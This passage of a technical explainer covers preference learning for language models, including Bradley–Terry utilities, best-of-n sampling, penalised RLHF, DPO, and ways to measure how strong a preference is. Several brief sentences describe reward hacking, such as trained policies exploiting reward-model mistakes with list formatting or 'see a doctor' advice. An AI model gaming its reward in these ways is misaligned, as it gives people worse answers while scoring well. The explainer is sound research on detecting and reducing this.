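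Borda ranking can also override majorities. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia describe a dataset in which A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but Bradley–Terry ranks B first, with a score of 0.32 against 0 for A and −1.26 for C, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like methods, which can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. Noothigattu and colleagues also sampled three-item datasets in which the majorities formed a consistent ranking, and Bradley–Terry contradicted that ranking in 16.6% of them.

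Merging datasets can cause a similar surprise. Suppose A beats C by 6 to 4 in each of two datasets. In the first, C also beats B by 100 to 1, and in the second, B also beats A by 100 to 1. Utilities fitted to either dataset alone rank A above C, but utilities fitted to both together rank C above A.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, even when comparisons are pooled, A never scores lower than B if A does better than B both head-to-head and against every other item. Adding another win for A over B can only raise A's score relative to every other item and lower B's.

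Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned order agrees with mean utility if people's deviations from the mean are independent across items and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each item. The grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most advice. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover even the order of the mean utilities from comparisons. The mean also may not be the right target, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging also requires a common unit for different people's utilities, which their choices don't provide.

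One way to detect hidden disagreement is to train a network that gives each response a mean score and a variance, then calculate r², the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. In one test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method gave lower figures (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so there is no fixed threshold for detecting disagreement, but r² was lowest for the combined data in both versions.

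On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness data. Scoring each response by a pessimistic estimate from its utility distribution reduced the rate to between 13% and 20%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

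### What a split vote can mean

A split vote can come from individuals who waver, from camps that firmly disagree, or from people who have no preference but had to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way choices can't separate these three explanations, however many choices are collected. The choices determine only the average preference.

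Asking the same people the same question twice helps separate lasting disagreement between people from wavering by each person. If 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, two different people disagree 48% of the time, while one person asked twice never changes their answer. If everyone wavers and picks A 60% of the time, two people disagree 48% of the time and one person changes their answer equally often. The difference between the two rates measures the lasting disagreement. This assumes that only stable taste links a person's two answers, so people who remember and repeat their earlier answer will make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

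Researchers have to let people say they have no preference in order to count them. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tried to determine whether to respond to a split in people's choices by averaging out noise, personalising the model or asking a better question. Anonymous choices alone did about as well as guessing. Repeated questions revealed groups with firm opposing preferences, and an option to abstain revealed people with no preference, but only the two together reliably identified all three cases.

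In the group where 60% prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 10, asking people the same question repeatedly would show that 60% consistently choose A and 40% consistently choose B, but not that those who choose B care ten times as much.

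## Which uses survive a change in the utility's scale or shape

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because a monotonic transformation of the reward "won't affect optimization results". They say this holds for searching through sampled responses and for contextual bandits, in which a program picks one response to each prompt and earns that response's reward. But developers also average rewards, add them, compare them across prompts and train policies on them.

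*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. Data are sufficient for a use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. We can therefore check whether the result of each use changes when the utilities of the three chatbot answers go from 2, 1 and 0 to 8, 1 and 0. We can also check whether it changes when we rescale all the utilities or add a prompt offset.

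### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest score. Suppose n is 4 and the model writes A, B and C equally often, with A scoring highest and C lowest. The program returns A unless all four responses are B or C, which has probability (2/3)⁴, or 19.8%. So it returns A 80.2% of the time, B 18.5% and C 1.2%. These percentages depend only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves them unchanged, even if each prompt has a different transformation.

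*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) describes how to train a model to imitate best-of-n sampling, using an objective that also depends only on the ranking of the rewards. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning, which is sensitive to the rewards' scale. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n is optimal for win rate, which is how often its responses beat the original model's. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking, because sampling more responses also produces more that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

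Choosing n requires more than the order of the utilities, because whether a gain justifies twice the computation depends on its size. Going from four responses to eight raises A's share from 80% to 96%. Average utility rises by 0.17 if the utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and by 1.12 if they are 8, 1 and 0.

A softer version of the method also loses the protection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a program that chooses among the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/λ). The developer sets λ, and larger values keep the results closer to those of the original model. Cubing the utilities changes these probabilities, because they depend on the gaps between rewards. As n grows, the results approach those of the trained policy described next.

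### Training a policy with a penalty

RLHF changes the probabilities with which a model gives its responses. Let ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives response y to a prompt, and π(y) the probability that the new policy gives it. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/ref(y)),

where r is the reward and both averages are over the new policy's responses. The average on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty.

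We can find the best policy in four steps:

- Define a candidate policy π*(y) = ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Here Z is the sum of ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
- Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β·log Z.
- Substitute this for r(y) in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving β·log Z − β × average of log(π(y)/π*(y)).
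- The policy has no effect on β·log Z. The remaining average is the divergence between π and π*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy.

Training therefore aims to multiply each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, the best policies are:

| Utilities | β | A | B | C |
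|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 8, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 8, 1, 0 | 5.42 | 0.665 | 0.183 | 0.152 |

Adding 10 to every utility multiplies every exponential by exp(10/β), and Z by the same amount, so the prompt offset cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this in two lemmas: reward functions that differ only by prompt offsets predict the same choices and have the same best policy. This use therefore doesn't need the offset, which comparisons within a prompt can't reveal.

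Doubling the utilities has the same effect as halving β. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one that works best is therefore also correcting for an unknown scale.

No value of β corrects for cubing. With utilities of 8, 1 and 0, a β of 5.42 gives A the same share as in the first row, but the policy then gives C almost as often as B. Two reward models that rank all responses in the same order can therefore produce quite different policies, so the claim by Sun and colleagues fails here. The claim holds again as β approaches zero, because the policy then always gives the top response, whatever the gaps. But developers need the penalty to keep the policy from exploiting an imperfect reward model.

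A single β also can't correct for noise that differs between prompts. Suppose people's judgements are twice as noisy for tax answers as for poems, although they care equally about both. The fitted gaps for the tax answers are then half as large, which has the same effect as doubling β for those prompts alone. The policy gives the best poem 67% of the time but the best tax answer only 51%.

### Training on win rates

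Developers can make penalised training depend only on the order of the utilities by changing the reward. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each response's reward with its chance of beating a random response from the reference model to the same prompt, counting a tie as half a win. In our example, these chances are 0.833 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.167 for C, whether the utilities are 2, 1, 0 or 8, 1, 0. With a β of 1, the best policy in both cases gives A 45% of the time, B 32% and C 23%.

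This changes the goal from average utility to win rate. The gap between two responses now depends on how many of the reference model's responses rank between them, much as in the Borda count. Someone who would accept a few more mediocre answers to avoid a disastrous one can't express that preference through win rates.

Balashankar and colleagues also transform these win rates to suit how the developer will use the trained model. For models later used with best-of-n sampling, or given a safety test that takes the worst of n responses, their method raised win rates by up to 3–8% over other training methods.

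### Choosing under risk

Suppose an assistant can give answer B for certain, or try something more ambitious that produces A 40% of the time and C otherwise. If A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the ambitious option has an expected utility of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so B is better. If the utilities are 8, 1 and 0, its expected utility is 3.2, so the ambitious option is better. It needs more than a 50% chance of producing A in the first case and more than 12.5% in the second. Between those two probabilities, the right choice depends on more than the order of the utilities, which is the same in both cases. A positive affine transformation doesn't affect the choice, because it changes the expected utilities of both options in the same way.

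Most interactive tasks involve this kind of risk, since an agent can't be sure what its actions will lead to. Skalse and colleagues compare many kinds of data in this setting, assuming unlimited amounts of each. Most are enough to find the best policy for the environment the data came from, but error-free comparisons aren't, because they show only which option ranks higher. Noisy comparisons are enough if the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

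People could also compare the gambles directly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that consistent choices between gambles identify a utility up to an affine transformation, which is enough for choosing under risk. A Bradley–Terry utility might not match this one, because its gaps reflect how consistently people prefer one option to another instead of how willing they are to gamble.

A reward that works in one environment can fail in another. Suppose an action leads to outcomes X and Y equally often. Rewards of 2 for X and 0 for Y have the same average as rewards of 1 for each, so an expert's choice of actions can't distinguish them. If X later becomes nine times as likely as Y, the action is worth 1.8 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave the value of an action completely unconstrained wherever the new environment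 changes the probabilities of its outcomes.

Adding a constant can also matter when rewards accumulate over time, as in the work by Christiano and colleagues on robots and Atari games. If the network's score for every moment rises by 1, a ten-second clip gains more than a five-second one. The added constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it teaches an agent to prolong or shorten them. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between clips of different lengths can determine the constant.

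### Adding several rewards

Developers often train separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then add the scores. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and response B scores 1 and 1.5. B wins, 2.5 to 2. If the people judging harmlessness had been twice as noisy, B's harmlessness score would have been 0.75 and A would have won. Multiplying both rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the winner, but rescaling only one, or changing the spacing between its scores while keeping their order, can. Such changes can therefore affect best-of-n sampling when the score is a sum, though not when it comes from a single reward model.

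Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that even a single Bradley–Terry reward has the wrong shape for training a policy. Suppose people prefer one response to a good reference answer 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time. Most people would see little difference between the two responses. But their rewards differ by 2.3, so with a β of 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10.

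They start by defining a "good" response as one that would beat a chosen reference answer. The policy they want multiplies each reference probability by the probability that the response is good, with an exponent to control the strength. From the derivation above, penalised training gives this policy if the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

new reward = log(sigmoid(r(response) − r(reference answer))).

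This transformation keeps the order but flattens the scale above the reference answer. In the 99% and 99.9% example, the factor of 10 falls to 1.01. If B is the reference answer in our running example, the best policy for utilities of 2, 1 and 0 gives A 49% of the time instead of 67%. For utilities of 8, 1 and 0, it gives A 57% of the time instead of 99.9%. The transformation greatly reduces but doesn't remove the effect of an overestimated gap at the top.

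The transformed rewards are also useful to add, because adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one response beats the reference answer 90% of the time on each of two qualities, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their ordinary rewards have the same total, because the second response's strength makes up for its weakness. With the transformed rewards, the first response has a 0.81 probability of being good on both qualities and the second has 0.45, so training favours the first by a factor of 1.8. This assumes that, for a given response, judgements of the two qualities are independent.

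Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For harmlessness, the reference answer was a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. At every distance from the starting model, policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than policies trained on the ordinary reward. The policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on tricks such as formatting everything as a list or telling people to see a doctor. The combined reward also did better, both in training and in best-of-n sampling. The judges were language models and another reward model trained on the same preferences, so the results may not carry over fully to human judges.

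### Fixed thresholds

A developer might show users any answer that scores above 5 and send the rest to a human. With the earlier scores for poems (2, 1 and 0) and tax answers (12, 11 and 10), every poem would go to a human and every tax answer would be shown. The arbitrary prompt offset is harmless in penalised training, but it makes a fixed threshold unreliable. Rescaling or cubing the scores can also change which answers pass, unless the developer changes the threshold to match.

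Wang and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments when they left out the reference answer, which amounts to using 0 as the standard for every prompt. Performance fell below that of the ordinary reward. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to training, as expected from the derivation.

Setting a threshold relative to a reference answer to the same prompt cancels the offset. The rule "accept anything better than the reference answer" then requires only that the utility rank answers correctly. The rule "accept anything that people would prefer to the reference answer at least 80% of the time" also requires the correct scale, because the utility gap must be at least 1.39 in units of noise.

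### One approach for many prompts

The contextual bandit setting assumes that the program can choose separately for each prompt. A language model often can't, because it can't predict which prompts call for which approach. Suppose it has to handle three maths problems in the same style. A direct style is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three problems, and a careful style that checks its own steps is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The careful style is better overall, by 2.3 to 2, but an annotator prefers the direct style on two of the three problems. The annotator would give the same answers if the careful style were worth only 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which would make the direct style better by 2 to 0.7. No training method that uses only error-free comparisons can select the better style in both cases.

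Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of m ways of responding, and later training as learning which to use for which prompt. They assume that the annotator never makes a mistake and that the developer can ask any number of questions during training. They also assume that there are far more possible prompts than ways of responding or internal categories for sorting prompts, so the model can't learn the ideal choice for each prompt separately.

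Under these assumptions, for any pretrained model and any training method, there is some utility function for which the method does badly. For that function, the best model that training could have produced has an average utility at least on the order of √m times that of the model the method produces, where m is the number of ways of responding. With m = 100, that is a factor of roughly 10, up to a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. This is a worst-case result, so typical losses could be much smaller.

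Noise doesn't always help. If people choose A over B with probability u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)), where u is the utility that training should maximise, the factor rises to the order of m. Multiplying every utility for one prompt by 10 doesn't change these probabilities. Taking logarithms turns that multiplier into a prompt offset, which doesn't matter in the sigmoid version of the model. But when we average u itself over prompts, the multiplier determines how much each prompt counts.

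If utility differences follow the sigmoid with the same noise scale for every prompt, the gaps are comparable and the theorem doesn't apply. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi accept this but doubt that noise is a reliable guide to strength of preference, particularly for reasoning. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they paired two correct answers, only one of which backtracked to check its work. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. If backtracking is a slight disadvantage on most problems but leads to the correct answer on a few difficult ones, training on comparisons like these will remove it.

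One proposal is to tell annotators to call a tie unless one response is much better, which works when success is nearly all-or-nothing. Collecting a few numerical judgements helps more generally. If their number is proportional to log²(m), the loss stays within a constant factor however large m is.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model because it reverses the derivation of the penalised policy. The second step of the derivation gives the reward for which any policy π would be the best one:

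r(y) = β·log(π(y)/ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β·log(π(A)/ref(A)) − β·log(π(B)/ref(B))).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a shared-weight network whose utility is β log(π(y)/ref(y)), where π is the policy and ref is the reference model. The same language model scores both responses, and the training loss is the same as for a reward model.

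In the running example, with a β of 1, the policy gives the three answers 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. The log-ratios are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, which are the utilities 2, 1 and 0 with 1.31 subtracted from each. The prompt offset is fixed because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, but its value is only a convention.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this design doesn't restrict what the network can learn, because every reward function matches some policy's log-ratios up to an offset that depends only on the prompt. In their experiments on controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding conversations, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was at least as effective as RLHF with a separate reward model.

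A developer who has a separate reward model but distrusts the spacing of its utilities can still use best-of-n sampling, which depends only on their order. DPO has no such fallback during training, because the policy's probabilities encode the fitted utilities. If the sigmoid is the wrong link function and distorts the gaps between utilities, it also distorts the policy.

### Training a policy when the link is unknown

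Kallus's identification theorem shows that if the link is unknown but the data are rich enough, only the overall scale and the prompt offsets remain undetermined. The offsets don't affect penalised training. To deal with the scale, Kallus sets a budget for the policy's average divergence from the reference model instead of fixing β. Multiplying all rewards by 3 then leaves the policy unchanged, because the β that meets the budget also triples.

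Kallus proposes three methods, all of which use the policy's log-ratios as utilities, as DPO does:

- PSPO alternates between two steps. It fits the best increasing curve from utility gaps to choices, then improves the policy while holding that curve fixed.
- OSPO estimates the chance of each choice by averaging over comparisons with similar gaps. Small errors in this estimate have only a second-order effect on the policy. The method can't tell a utility from its reverse, so a final check against the actual choices corrects the sign.
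- RSPO compares one comparison with another. Its practical version adds the winner's lead in two comparisons and applies the logistic loss to the total, so it still relies partly on the sigmoid.

Kallus proves that idealised versions of all three converge to the best policy as the data grow. The versions that can train a neural network are approximations, which the proofs don't fully cover.

Both experiments simulated choices and gradually moved the link away from the sigmoid. At the first experiment's most extreme setting, the simulated people barely notice small differences. They choose the better option 51% of the time when the gap is 0.5, 75% when it is 1.5 and 99.9% when it is 3. With the ordinary sigmoid at the same steepness, a gap of 0.5 would give 88%.

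In that experiment, Kallus trained small networks on 1,000 comparisons among ten possible actions and repeated the training 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the link was a sigmoid. As the link moved away from a sigmoid, DPO got worse, and RSPO declined less at first but then got worse too. OSPO did best throughout, while PSPO earned less reward than OSPO but was almost unaffected by the change in link.

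The other experiment trained a Qwen3 language model with 0.6 billion parameters on pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, with a Skywork reward model supplying the true rewards. DPO again fell behind as the link moved away from the sigmoid. This time RSPO was the most stable of the new methods, while PSPO and OSPO were noisier. Because the experiment was repeated only four times, Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. The experiments don't measure how far real people's choices depart from the sigmoid, which determines how much these methods would help in practice.

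*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) does not estimate the link or any utilities. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, collects batches of results from the old and new versions, and gets a human judgment of which batch is better. It repeats the comparison with fresh batches, takes a majority vote, and moves the policy in the winning direction. Given enough comparisons and large enough batches, it provably approaches a point where small changes no longer help.

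The batches supply the cardinal information. Suppose one policy always gives B, and another gives A 40% of the time and C otherwise. An annotator who never makes mistakes and compares single answers prefers the first policy's answer 60% of the time, whether the utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 or 8, 1 and 0. If the same annotator compared a large batch from each policy, they would pick the first policy under the first set of utilities and the second policy under the second set. But the annotator must judge each batch by its average utility, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may do this poorly for large batches.

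### What each use needs

The table shows whether each use gives the same result after each of three changes to the utilities. "Cube" stands for any monotone transformation that changes the spacing between utilities.

| Use | Cube | Multiply by 3 | Add a separate constant for each prompt | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n, one reward | Same | Same | Same | Order within each prompt |
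| Penalised training or DPO with β fixed | Changes | Changes | Same | Gaps within each prompt, in a known unit |
| Penalised training with a divergence budget | Changes | Same | Same | Ratios of gaps, with one unit for all prompts |
| Penalised training on win rates | Same | Same | Same | Order within each prompt |
| Choice under risk, one prompt | Changes | Same | Same | Ratios of gaps |
| Sum of several rewards, picking the best | Changes | Same only if every reward is multiplied | Same | Gaps, with one unit for all rewards |
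| One approach for many prompts | Changes | Same | Same | Ratios of gaps, with one unit for all prompts |
| "Better than the reference answer" | Same | Same | Same | Order within each prompt |
| Fixed threshold for all prompts | Changes | Changes | Changes | Scores that are comparable across prompts |

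## Asking how strong a preference is

Several of the uses above require knowing the size of the gaps between utilities, often in the same unit for every prompt. Ordinary comparisons reveal these sizes only if people contradict themselves often enough and the researcher has correctly guessed the pattern of contradictions. A researcher can instead ask a different question or record more than the choice. The table shows how someone with steady tastes would respond to five such measurements of the three chatbot answers.

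| What we ask or record | Utilities 2, 1, 0 | Utilities 8, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain, or a 30% chance of A and otherwise C? | B | The gamble |
| Is the step from B to A bigger than the step from C to B? | No, they are equal | Yes |
| What is getting A instead of B worth, if getting B instead of C is worth $1? | $1 | $7 |
| Does A meet a fixed standard, set at a utility of 5? | No | Yes |
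| Which choice is quicker, A over B or B over C? | Neither | A over B |

Any one of these would separate the two sets of utilities, which error-free comparisons can't do.

### Lotteries

The gamble in the first row is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 under the first set of utilities and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 under the second. B is worth 1 in both, so the person's choice between B and the gamble rules out one set. To measure B's utility exactly, we can set C's utility to 0 and A's to 1, then vary the chance of A until the person is indifferent. B's utility equals that chance, which is 0.5 for the first set and 0.125 for the second. Ten questions that each halve the remaining range are enough for most purposes.

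This fixes the utility up to an affine transformation if the person's choices between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble with A as one possible outcome to the same gamble with B in its place. A person who puts extra value on certainty violates this condition, and might refuse the 30% gamble even with utilities of 8, 1 and 0.

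People also waver about gambles. If their answers are as noisy as in ordinary comparisons, they take the gamble 40% of the time under the first set of utilities and 80% under the second. A single answer is therefore fairly weak evidence, so we would need to repeat the question.

Gambles within one prompt don't show how much that prompt matters compared with others. Whitfill and Slocum treat a language model as a collection of lotteries over responses, one for each prompt. If a developer's preferences between whole models obey the usual axioms, a reward function represents them, and it is unique up to one scale shared by all prompts and a separate offset for each prompt. To find the shared scale, you have to ask a question that spans two prompts, such as whether the developer would rather improve the model's poem or its tax answer. They leave lottery questions to future work.

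### Comparing two differences

We can avoid gambles by asking whether the step from B to A is bigger than the step from C to B. Baccelli and Mongin suggest a question of this kind, about exchanges. With only three items, a "yes" fits utilities of 8, 1 and 0 for A, B and C as well as it fits 100, 1 and 0. Adding items narrows the range of utilities that fit. If we find items that climb from B to A in seven steps, each as large as the step from C to B, the gap between A and B is seven times the gap between B and C.

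Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that generalizes this. The order of all the differences in utility identifies the utility function up to an affine transformation if the set of items is rich enough, differences add up consistently, and no difference is infinitely larger than another. These conditions resemble Debreu's, but the theorem doesn't rely on noisy choices because people judge the differences directly.

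Comparing the strength of two preferences takes more reading, since a question can involve four different responses. There are also far more questions to choose from, since 1,000 items form about 125 billion pairs of pairs. People may have no stable view on whether they prefer one poem to another more strongly than they prefer one tax answer to another. They may also report how easily they noticed a difference instead of how much they cared about it.

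### Graded answers

A cheaper option is to let people say that a response is "slightly" or "clearly" better. Suppose they say "clearly" whenever the difference they perceive exceeds a cutoff c. If the noise is logistic with scale b, then

log odds of choosing A = gap/b,

log odds of calling A clearly better = (gap − c)/b.

If we use c as the unit, these two equations have two unknowns, so graded answers can separate the gap from the noise even when the noise differs between pairs, which ordinary choices can't do. In the earlier example, utilities of 8, 1 and 0 gave the same choice probabilities as utilities of 2, 1 and 0 because the noise scale for A and B was 7. In both cases, people choose A over B 73% of the time. But with c equal to 1, they call A clearly better 50% of the time when its utility is 2 and 70% of the time when its utility is 8.

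This calculation requires repeated answers about each pair and a fixed cutoff. If one annotator says "slightly" where another would say "clearly", or if people apply a stricter cutoff to tax answers than to poems, the estimated gaps will be wrong.

### Money

Whitfill and Slocum prove, as do Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, that no training method can always find the best model from error-free choices between responses. Two developers may agree on every comparison within a prompt, while one cares more about poems and the other about tax answers. Any method would then produce the same model for both, even if they wanted different ones.

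Their remedy is to ask for the most a person would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Training then minimises

(better response's score − worse response's score − amount)².

This is the squared loss from IPO, with the stated amount in place of the engineer's fixed target. If utility rises linearly with money and the data cover enough responses, the network recovers the utility gap, in dollars, between any two responses to the same prompt. Gaps from different prompts are then in the same unit, but each prompt's offset is still undetermined.

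Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five annotators, who reported informally that each took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. Some judgements used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of dollars. One annotator gave 6.34 for a proper list of data structures over a response containing only a spreadsheet error. Another pair, two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family", got 0.13.

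A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92% less squared error than one trained only on choices, so the amounts carry information that the choice-trained model lacked. But the test scored both models against other stated amounts, so it can't show that the amounts measure utility correctly. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry model because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. That argument is weaker, since Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in judging a given pair, not for utility gaps across a dataset.

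In a better test, annotators chose which of two simple models they preferred overall. The models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge each model as a whole. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 of 401 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO did so 33% of the time.

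With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the results were more mixed:

| Measure | DPO on choices | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference is mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on preference strength lowered accuracy somewhat on style and raised it somewhat where people said they cared more, as intended. On Arena-Hard, it produced 55% more wins, but the starting win rate was very low.

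One objection is that a dollar means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, so that everyone's amounts vary equally. This removes the effect of wealth, but also real differences in how much people care. It also distorts the scale if one annotator receives pairs whose options differ more than another's. They avoid part of the problem by taking the developer's preference as the target, so annotators only help measure it.

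The annotators also never paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to argue that paid and unpaid amounts usually don't differ much. If people overstate every amount by half, the rescaling cancels the error. But if they exaggerate the value of safety fixes more than that of good jokes, the ratios change and no rescaling can correct them.

### Fixed thresholds

Annotators could also judge each response separately against two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a network that gives each response a mean utility and a standard deviation for Gaussian noise around it. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because they don't set a zero or a unit for utility.

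Two thresholds supply the zero and the unit. Let T₁ and T₂ be the lower and higher thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores of how often the response passes each one. Then

z₁ = (mean − T₁)/s and z₂ = (mean − T₂)/s,

where s is the standard deviation. Subtracting gives s = (T₂ − T₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and the mean is T₁ + s·z₁.

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer passes the first 97.7% of the time and the second 50% of the time, the normal scores are 2 and 0, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If it passes the second 93.3% of the time instead, the normal scores are 2 and 1.5, so its mean is 8 and its standard deviation is 4.

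The thresholds fix the utility scale much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Because they are the same for every prompt, they also fix the prompt offsets, which questions about differences don't determine. The method needs only a label of "bad", "normal" or "good" for each response. But it brings back the calibration problem of ratings, since annotators may hold different standards, or relax them for difficult prompts. It also provides little information about the utility of a response that always passes both thresholds.

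Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which several annotators or language models had judged each pair. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, 73.2% with a Gaussian model without thresholds, and 78.4–82.1% with versions that had thresholds. With another dataset, accuracy on a second benchmark, PPE-P, rose only from 60.9% to between 61.4% and 63.0%. Policies trained with the thresholds were also more resistant to reward hacking.

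But the threshold labels came from a strong reward model or a language-model judge, not from people. Some of the improvement could therefore come from copying a better model's knowledge. The experiments don't show whether human annotators can apply two thresholds consistently.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses similar "good", "normal" and "bad" labels to tie scores to bands on a fixed scale. Across four model sizes, the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. A small gain is expected because these benchmarks mostly test the order of responses, and the labels are more useful for deciding whether a response is good enough to show.

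### Response times

People tend to choose faster when one option seems much better. Recording the time costs almost nothing, and it can compensate for not knowing the distribution of the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that a larger perceived difference produces a quicker choice, without specifying how much quicker. Suppose a reader chooses between A and B 100 times:

| Time limit | A chosen by then | B chosen by then |
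|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 10 |
| 2 seconds | 35 | 25 |
| None | 60 | 40 |

If A is ahead at every time limit, A has the higher average utility. Each time limit corresponds to some size of perceived difference, though we don't know which. Being ahead at every limit means that, for any given size, differences at least that large favour A at least as often as B. The average difference must then favour A too, whatever the shape of the noise.

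The test is sometimes inconclusive. In the earlier example, answer A contained a joke that worked on the reader 30% of the time. The reader would choose A quickly when the joke worked and B slowly otherwise, so A would be chosen more often at short time limits and B at long ones. The test therefore wouldn't wrongly favor B, but it couldn't establish that A is better.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which gaps are larger. Suppose A's average lead over B is m, and the reader chooses A with probability p. By symmetry, the perceived lead exceeds 2m as often as it falls below zero, which happens with probability 1 − p. The fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices for A are therefore those with a perceived lead above 2m. The slowest choice in this group has a perceived lead just above 2m, so its response time gets shorter as m grows. When we compare this time across pairs,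 a shorter time means a larger gap.

This method distinguishes utilities of 8, 1, 0 from 2, 1, 0 even when different noise scales make the choice probabilities identical. With p at 73.1%, we look at the quickest 37% of choices in each pair. Under 2, 1, 0, the cutoff times for A over B and B over C are equal, because both correspond to a lead of 2. Under 8, 1, 0, the cutoff for A over B comes sooner than the one for B over C, because it corresponds to a lead of 14. Repeating this for many pairs would give the order of the gaps, which Suppes and Winet's theorem requires.

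Both tests require many timed answers about the same pair. They also assume that the relation between perceived difference and answer speed is the same throughout, which isn't true if one pair takes longer to read than another.

### A loss built on a model of deciding

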